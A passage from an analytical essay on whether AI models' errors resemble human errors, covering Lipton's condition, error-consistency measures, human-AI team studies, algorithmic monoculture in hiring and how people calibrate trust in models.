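In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a similar result. Suppose that the AI is more accurate than the human, and that the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree. The pair then outperforms both members exactly when the human's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the cases that justify an override "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should override the prediction. However, people also mistakenly believe they have found such exceptions.

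### Errors that do more harm

Suppose each of the 40 errors that only Model B makes does ten times as much harm as any other error. The human's 100 errors then do 100 units of harm, while Model B's 50 errors do 10 + 400 = 410 units.

This is a good objection to comparing error rates, but it largely doesn't apply to Lipton's condition. Model A is wrong only where the human is also wrong. So however anyone weights the cases, Model A does no more harm than the human, as long as its wrong answers are no worse than the human's in the same cases. People who care most about avoiding new kinds of disaster could therefore reasonably prefer A to B.

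But two wrong answers to the same case can differ greatly. *Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical paper on medical ethics, describes "strange errors", which people would consider radically wrong and which result from input features that people don't notice or think irrelevant. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. A medical model might similarly diagnose a brain tumour as meningitis. If a doctor had mistaken the same tumour for a similar type, a simple count of errors would treat the two mistakes as a shared error, although the model's answer might lead to much worse treatment. To rule this out, the condition would have to require that the model never does more harm than the human.

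*Trustworthy AI* also compares an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases with a model that is right in 990, and argues that these figures alone are not enough to decide which to believe when they disagree. Still, the oncologist makes five times as many errors, so the model does more harm overall only if its average error is more than five times as harmful. The paper acknowledges that rejecting every model that makes strange errors would mean replacing some accurate models with less accurate ones, which is hard to justify where accuracy matters more.

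Institutions also already know how to catch familiar mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments, and that casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. If a model made human-like mistakes, the same kinds of safeguard could catch them. But organisations can also develop new safeguards, such as asking a language model the same question many times in slightly different words, which few human experts would tolerate, and combining the answers.

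### When the human mistakes are prejudiced

Some human errors are unjust. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 60 qualified applicants because of their age, and a model wrongly rejects 50 of the same 60 and makes no other mistakes. The model meets Lipton's condition and makes fewer errors than the recruiters, but it still discriminates against 50 people. Performing at least as well as people, often called human parity, does not make a model's decisions acceptable if the human decisions were unacceptable. Lipton warns that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that a model behaves acceptably, and the same is true of a comparison with human errors.

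The comparison is even less useful if the labels come from the recruiters' own decisions, because the recruiters are then right by definition. A model that recommended all 60 applicants would appear to make 60 errors that no human makes, and it would not meet the condition because it had corrected the prejudice.

A defender can reply that no perfectly fair process is available, so the employer has to choose between the model and the recruiters. Without the model, 60 people would suffer discrimination instead of 50. If there are no other options, this is a good reason to prefer the model for now. It does not make the 50 rejections lawful or fair, and an employer that knows about the pattern may be able to change the model or the hiring process.

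### Reviewers with the same blind spots

An ideal reviewer cannot rescue Model A because the human and the model fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time. How much they can help each other depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, the share of cases that both get wrong is

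e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two radiologists trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb, the correlation between their errors, ρ, might be 0.8. Both are then wrong in about 21 percent of cases, so an ideal choice between their answers would lower the error rate by only about 4 percentage points. If their expertise differs and ρ is 0.4, both are wrong in about 14 percent of cases, and an ideal choice would lower the error rate by about 11 points. Guo and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions about confidence, no rule that combines the two radiologists' answers and confidence would probably improve on a single radiologist when ρ is 0.8.

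Defenders of Lipton could accept all this. If a reviewer with the same blind spots as the model adds nothing, that reviewer can be dropped without loss. But a specialist from another field or a laboratory test might catch errors that the reviewer and the model share, so the model may still need to be checked.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed, so a person and a model may also reach the right answer when both start out wrong. In one of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 245 cases, the final decision was right even though both the endoscopist and the system were wrong at first. In 173 others, the endoscopist abandoned an answer that both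 had got right.

Developers might instead try to make models err differently from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to do this by prompting language models to correct for human errors, take a contrarian view or rely on different information. Few of these prompts improved combined forecasts, and the gains were small.

### Which human

Lipton compared models with "humans", but people differ widely in ability. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people recruited online on tasks that included long documents, difficult science questions and conversations in which someone might be lying. Individuals were right 43.5 percent of the time, and the majority answers of small groups, usually three people, were right 49.9 percent of the time. Groups therefore avoid some of the errors that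 individuals make, so a model that shares those errors could meet the condition when compared with an individual but not with a group.

The choice matters even more with experts. Suppose a specialist gets only 30 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example wrong. Model A gets 80 wrong, so it makes at least 50 errors that the specialist would not. Replacing the original human with Model A would reduce the number of errors by 20, but replacing the specialist would increase it by 50.

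It makes sense to compare the model with whoever would otherwise decide. If a clinic has only a junior doctor at night, that means the junior doctor, because no specialist is there to read the scans. But a model that passes this comparison may fail when compared with the specialist who arrives in the morning, and a hospital elsewhere cannot rely on the result. Even one person's errors vary, since a tired radiologist may misread a scan on Friday that they would have read correctly on Monday.

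### One model in place of many people

Different people make different mistakes, but many organisations may use the same model and so repeat its mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 10 percent of the patients who have it, and their errors are independent. Both doctors miss it in only 1 percent of these patients. If both rely on a model that misses 8 percent, each doctor becomes more accurate, but a second opinion gives the same answer, so the disease goes undetected in 8 percent of these patients.

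The strictest version of Lipton's condition avoids this problem. If the model errs only on patients whom every doctor would misdiagnose, a second opinion would not have helped them. In the example, the model could miss the disease in at most 1 percent of patients. The objection still applies to weaker versions, in which the model errs only on patients whom an average doctor or a majority of doctors would misdiagnose. Buying models from several companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

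Researchers have studied this danger mostly in hiring, where they call reliance on a single algorithm *monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make employers' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found, in tests on standard fairness datasets, that the same individuals were more likely to get bad outcomes from all the systems when those systems shared training data.

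In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the effect in ten fairly small language models. They asked each model to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that includes teaching it to follow instructions. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, but it also made them agree more, and the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because the models had become less favourable to older applicants. Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of human employers, whose bias against Black applicants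 varied greatly from firm to firm.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not change how many jobs there are. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One candidate will go without a job whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person either way. The simulated employers in Bone and colleagues' study did not compete for a fixed pool of workers, so the rise to 17.3 percent does not mean unemployment would rise.

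The reply is persuasive about how many people are excluded, but it does not establish who they are. Hedden and Raghavan describe circumstances in which a shared algorithm makes a whole social group more likely to lose out, and others in which it makes this less likely. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm is responsible. The reply also does not apply to medicine, where diagnosing one patient correctly does not take a place from another.

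### Whether people and AI do better together

Lipton's third step says that supervision may help when a model errs where people are right. Experiments show that this benefit is hard to obtain. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

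The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
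| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people supervise an AI best on the tasks they do well themselves, where they have the least reason to hand over control.

The average loss may not hold for every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, a later analysis of generative AI by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 mostly newer papers and again found that combinations did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better member, by 0.35. AI agents found and read the papers, with only small checks by the researchers. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements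 included the AI working alone, which the comparison with the better member requires.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured b and c directly. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and groups of three people recruited online the same 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. Only the model was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and only the people were wrong on 15.5 percent. Replacing the people with the model would therefore lower the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. An ideal reviewer, who chose the correct answer whenever the model or the people gave it, would be right on 78.0 percent of the questions, compared with 65.3 percent for the model and 62.5 percent for the people.

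None of the methods they tried came close to that consistently. In one, people saw the model's three most likely answers, in random order and with brief reasons, before choosing their own. On questions the model had got wrong, groups with this help were right 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for groups without it. On questions the model had got right, groups with help were 7.3 points more accurate than those without. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove the help caused these differences. They also tried software that chose between the human and the AI answer, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even the best rules in each of 260 set-ups averaged 0.3 points worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Xu and colleagues did slightly better with a similar method, but it raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent.

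In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors with AI advice were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. When endoscopists in the study of bowel growths kept their own answer against the AI's advice, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent, while the AI alone achieved 73 percent. When radiologists in a study of knee scans kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77 percent, below the AI's 80 percent.

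Reviewers might catch more errors if they understood the model better, but the evidence is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although this does not prove that the explanations caused those gains. It also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Campagner and colleagues suggest software that, instead of giving persuasive explanations, shows doctors how reliable the model is on the case in front of them or offers alternative diagnoses.

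## How human-like model errors are, and how people respond to them

Lipton's condition is that a model err only where people also err. Researchers can check how close models come to meeting it by giving people and models the same cases. Most such comparisons have used image recognition, and they have generally found that a model's errors resemble a person's less than two people's errors resemble each other. One recent experiment suggests that users mind this difference less than the experimenters expected.

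### Error consistency

Two decision makers who are usually right will agree on most cases even if their mistakes have nothing in common. To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called *error consistency*, which they adapted from a statistic for comparing the judgments of two people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

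The two agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If one is right in a share p₁ of cases and the other in a share p₂, they would agree by chance in a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same cases. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means they agree less often than that.

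In the 1,000-case example, the human is right 90 percent of the time, Model A 92 percent and Model B 95 percent:

| | Model A and the human | Model B and the human |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.836 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 |
| κ | 0.144/0.164 ≈ 0.88 | 0.01/0.14 ≈ 0.07 |

Model B agrees with the human in 87 percent of cases, which sounds like a lot but is only one point more than chance.

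A high κ does not show that a model errs only where people do. Suppose a Model C gets 120 cases wrong, including all 100 that the human gets wrong. Its κ is about 0.90, higher than Model A's, although it makes 20 errors that the human does not. A Model D that gets only 10 of those 100 cases wrong, and no others, meets Lipton's condition but has a κ of about 0.17. κ falls when either the model or the human errs alone, while Lipton's condition concerns only the errors that the model makes alone.

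A high κ also doesn't show that a model reasons as people do. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to sorting a list, where two quite different procedures always produce the same result. A person and a model may also fail on the same photograph simply because it is blurry. A low κ between people and a model is more informative, because if people agree with each other well beyond chance and the model hardly agrees with them, it is probably doing something different.

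### Image recognition

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for recognising images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. People and networks both got about 96 percent of ordinary photographs right, which left few errors to compare, so most of the experiments used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock.

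On the pictures with conflicting textures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks agreed with each other much more; for example, κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.066, and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080. More accurate networks erred more like people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or pictures with conflicting textures.

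These networks are now old, but later work found a similar gap in models that outperform people. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), Liu, Wei and colleagues trained 13 classifiers on labels that people had given to small pictures of animals and vehicles. The people were right about 82 percent of the time, and the classifiers between 84.5 and 90 percent. But the classifiers' mistakes were more like each other's than like people's, even when each classifier had learned from a different person's labels.

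The classifiers also struggled with pictures that people found hard, as measured by how long people took or how much they disagreed. But people found the pictures that were hard for the classifiers only slightly harder than the rest. When a classifier had little confidence in its answer, people were more accurate, so they could take over those cases. Liu and colleagues built a simple system that combined people with classifiers, and it did better than people alone, classifiers alone or two classifiers together.

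Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, narrowed the gap with a different type of model. They turned Imagen, which creates pictures from text, into a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had Imagen reconstruct it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Across 17 sets of difficult images, Imagen's average κ with people was 0.31, a record at the time. ResNet-50 scored 0.21. ViT-22B, a very large conventional model, scored 0.26, although it was more accurate than Imagen (80 percent compared with 71). Imagen also relied on shape over texture about as strongly as people do. But it still agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other.

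Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) still find a gap between human and model errors in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* They argue that earlier comparisons mixed mild and severe image distortions. To separate the two, they measured how much each of 65 distortions lowered people's accuracy compared with clear images, and excluded those that left people guessing. They then compared models with people on moderately and severely distorted images.

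They also measured how often two decision makers give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. This can differ sharply from error consistency, which counts errors on the same picture as shared even if the answers differ. When the researchers reduced the contrast, people and models often failed on the same pictures but mistook them for different things.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, made the most consistently human-like errors. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer design, on moderately distorted images, but less human-like on severely distorted ones. A model that errs like people in mild fog might therefore not do so in thick fog. For some distortions, several models shared people's wrong answers almost as often as people shared each other's. But overall, no model came close to agreeing with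 people as much as people agreed with each other.

In the experiment on conflicting textures, even a network that erred exactly as another person does would have had a κ of only about 0.33 with any one participant. It would still have made many errors that the participant did not.

### Simple questions for recent models

None of the models in these studies was a recent chatbot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time.

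Four people also answered each of 315 candidate questions without calculators or other tools. They were least accurate on mathematics and following rules (76 percent) and on reasoning and language (77 percent), and most accurate on interpreting images (84 percent). The models were most accurate on mathematics and rules (98 percent) and least accurate on images (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

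These percentages do not show whether people or models are better at a category, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the 136 left after Kelly and colleagues removed those that people found hard or that had flaws. The researchers also wrote every candidate to make some model fail, so the set is not a fair sample of everyday questions. Only the order of the categories can be compared. Removing questions does not seem to have produced the models' order, since five models that helped to select the candidates showed the same order on all 315.

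People and models had opposite weaknesses across categories. On individual questions, how easily people answered did not predict whether a model would answer correctly. Among the 136 remaining questions, models were right 89 percent of the time on those that all four people answered correctly and 93 percent of the time on those that one person missed.

### Mistakes of a familiar kind

A model can make the same kinds of mistake as people even if it errs on different cases. About 40 percent of the model failures that Kelly and colleagues examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, as people also do. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed a key detail.

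*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared mistakes of this sort on puzzles from a collection called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers started with a program that solved the puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer that a person or a model had given.

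This worked for about half of the errors studied, for both people and models. The edited programs suggest that both tend to oversimplify and to settle for rules that fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, for instance, the right rule was to pick the least common object, but picking the rightmost object fitted the first two examples and not the third. The programs are guesses about the rule behind an answer, and more than one program often produced the same answer. Still, the study is good evidence that some of the models' errors resemble people's.

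Another approach classifies errors as human-like or non-human by how far the wrong answer is from the right one. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) count mistaking one cat breed for another as human-like, and mistaking a cat for a dog as non-human. In medical images, they count mistaking a malignant growth for a benign one, or the reverse, as non-human.

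This definition is easy to apply because it requires only a grouping of the labels, not human answers. But without human answers, it cannot establish which mistakes people make. Doctors, for example, sometimes mistake malignant growths for benign ones. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of the errors they call non-human, and explain that their real target is harmful errors. That is a sensible target, but people make harmful errors too.

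Their correction method adds two small models to an image classifier. One looks at the probabilities that the classifier gave to each label and predicts whether its answer is wrong. If so, the other predicts which type of error it is. When the second model predicts a non-human error, the system switches to the most probable label in the opposite group, for example from a type of benign growth to a type of malignant one. The method reduced non-human errors on all three sets of images:

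| Images | Non-human errors before | Non-human errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 | 1,702 | −7.7% |
| Skin lesions | 220 | 145 | −34.1% |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | −12.6% |

The largest improvement, on skin lesions, came entirely from fewer false alarms. The number of benign lesions that the system classified as malignant fell from 153 to 75, but the number of malignant lesions that it classified as benign rose from 67 to 70. With 78 fewer false alarms and three more missed cancers, the correction made the system worse if a missed cancer does more than 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. The prostate results were better, with missed cancers falling from 136 to 115. A count of all non-human errors combines false alarms with missed cancers, so a hospital would need to look at each separately.

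### What people infer from a correct answer

Nobody can test a language model on everything, so people try it on a few questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revealed how it had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, covering questions from 79 tasks.

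For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, they followed patterns that a computer could partly predict. For instance, they were more likely to revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

A more capable model can perform worse in use when people make reasonable but wrong guesses about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic but, after seeing the second solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets a third of them wrong. The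 first model gets none wrong because the user gives it only arithmetic.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight language models. If b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, the score for one question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

The number α sets how much it matters to recognise that a model will fail. It is 1 for a person who would use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a person who needs to be 99 percent sure. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best match when α was 1, with 0.569, and the worst when α was 99, with 0.379. It was right more often than smaller models, but people were also too confident in it.

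The best model at the higher standard scored only 0.392, so the differences there were small. Vafa and colleagues could not ask people about every pair of questions, so they estimated people's expectations with a program trained on their survey. The people in the survey saw only one answer before updating their expectations, and many users today have much more experience with language models. The study supports the general point that trust can be badly calibrated even when a model is very capable, but its scores are weak evidence about current models.

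### Errors on easy tasks

Many researchers expect people to lose trust in a model especially quickly when it fails at something easy. In earlier studies, people judged a model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks they considered easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such mistakes also change what people do.

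The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The price was random, and participants paid it only if it was no higher than their bid, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them.

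People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But the difficulty of the diagrams the tool had failed on hardly mattered. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

People may still respond to such errors. The standard error of the difference was about one cent, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about three cents, as large as the effect of two additional errors. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. This result needs confirmation,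 because Anthis and colleagues had not planned the comparison. It would make sense if people who follow AI have already learned that it fails at odd things.

The experiment also made it unusually easy to notice what kind of diagram the tool was bad at. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the errors clustered at either the simple end or the complex end.

### Whether models admit ignorance

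In a January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders gave two reasons why AI mistakes are harder to handle than human ones. Human mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also tend to know where they are weak and may answer "I don't know". According to the essay, language models make mistakes almost randomly across subjects and state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

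Results from late 2026 only partly support the claim about clustering. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, so errors clustered by subject, but within a subject they were much harder to predict. The researchers wrote four closely related versions of each question and asked each version six times. When one of the 12 best models got any version wrong, it usually got only that one wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A user could learn to be careful when a model counts objects in pictures, but could not easily tell which pictures it would miscount.

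Whether the claim about ignorance holds now depends on the model. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. It reasoned that most tests reward guessing because they penalise a wrong answer no more than no answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, rather than admits ignorance, when it fails to give the right answer.

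By late 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on particular settings, and 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had guessed 92 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra improved on that without losing accuracy.

The difference matters a great deal to users. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. If one guesses on 4 percent of the other 40, it gives about 2 wrong answers, or roughly 3 percent of all the answers it gives. If the other guesses on 51 percent, it gives about 20 wrong answers, or 25 percent of all the answers it gives. Both models have the same accuracy, but users can believe the first almost every time it answers.

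Models that admit ignorance about facts may not do so on other tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 percent of the cases they got wrong. They expressed some doubt more often, in 39 percent of failures for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A language model assigned these labels, and a second one found less doubt overall but ranked the companies in the same order. The researchers did not check how often models expressed doubt on correct answers, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the doubt was a useful warning.

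People don't always admit ignorance either. When Kelly and colleagues asked about a historical event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

### Human-like or predictable

Schneier and Sanders suggested that developers could respond to strange errors by training models to make more human-like mistakes, or that organisations could build new safeguards for the mistakes models actually make. The choice depends on whether people need model errors to resemble their own or only need to be able to predict them.

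Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is very unlike a person because it is far better at arithmetic and cannot do anything else. People rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. Predictability can be useful even when a model's errors are not human-like. Suppose the 40 errors that only Model B makes all fall among 60 scans from one old machine. The hospital can send those 60 scans to the human and let the model decide the rest. The model makes 10 errors on its share, so if the human makes 2, the total is 12, compared with 50 for Model B alone and 80 for the more human-like Model A. The hospital could not do this if the 40 errors were scattered at random, although the model's κ would still be 0.07.

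Human-like errors are useful mainly because they are easier for people to predict. Schneier and Sanders point out that most people can guess where others will go wrong because they have a lifetime of experience with human mistakes. If they could apply that experience to a model, they might understand its weaknesses after only a few questions. People can also learn these weaknesses through testing, experience with the model or a plain warning about what it does badly.

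Lipton's condition is an exception, because if a model made only errors that people would also make, people could give it every case without knowing which ones it would get wrong. But meeting this condition requires far closer agreement than researchers have found between people and image models, or even between two people. Predictable errors are therefore a better aim than human-like ones for most decisions about which cases to give a model.

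The experimental evidence for this conclusion is thin. Anthis and colleagues varied how human-like the errors were but always kept their pattern easy to see, so they could not directly compare the effects of human-likeness and visibility. They propose an experiment in which some participants see errors that occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect hidden patterns to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. They also suggest telling some participants exactly where the tool fails, which any organisation that has tested a model could already do for its own staff.
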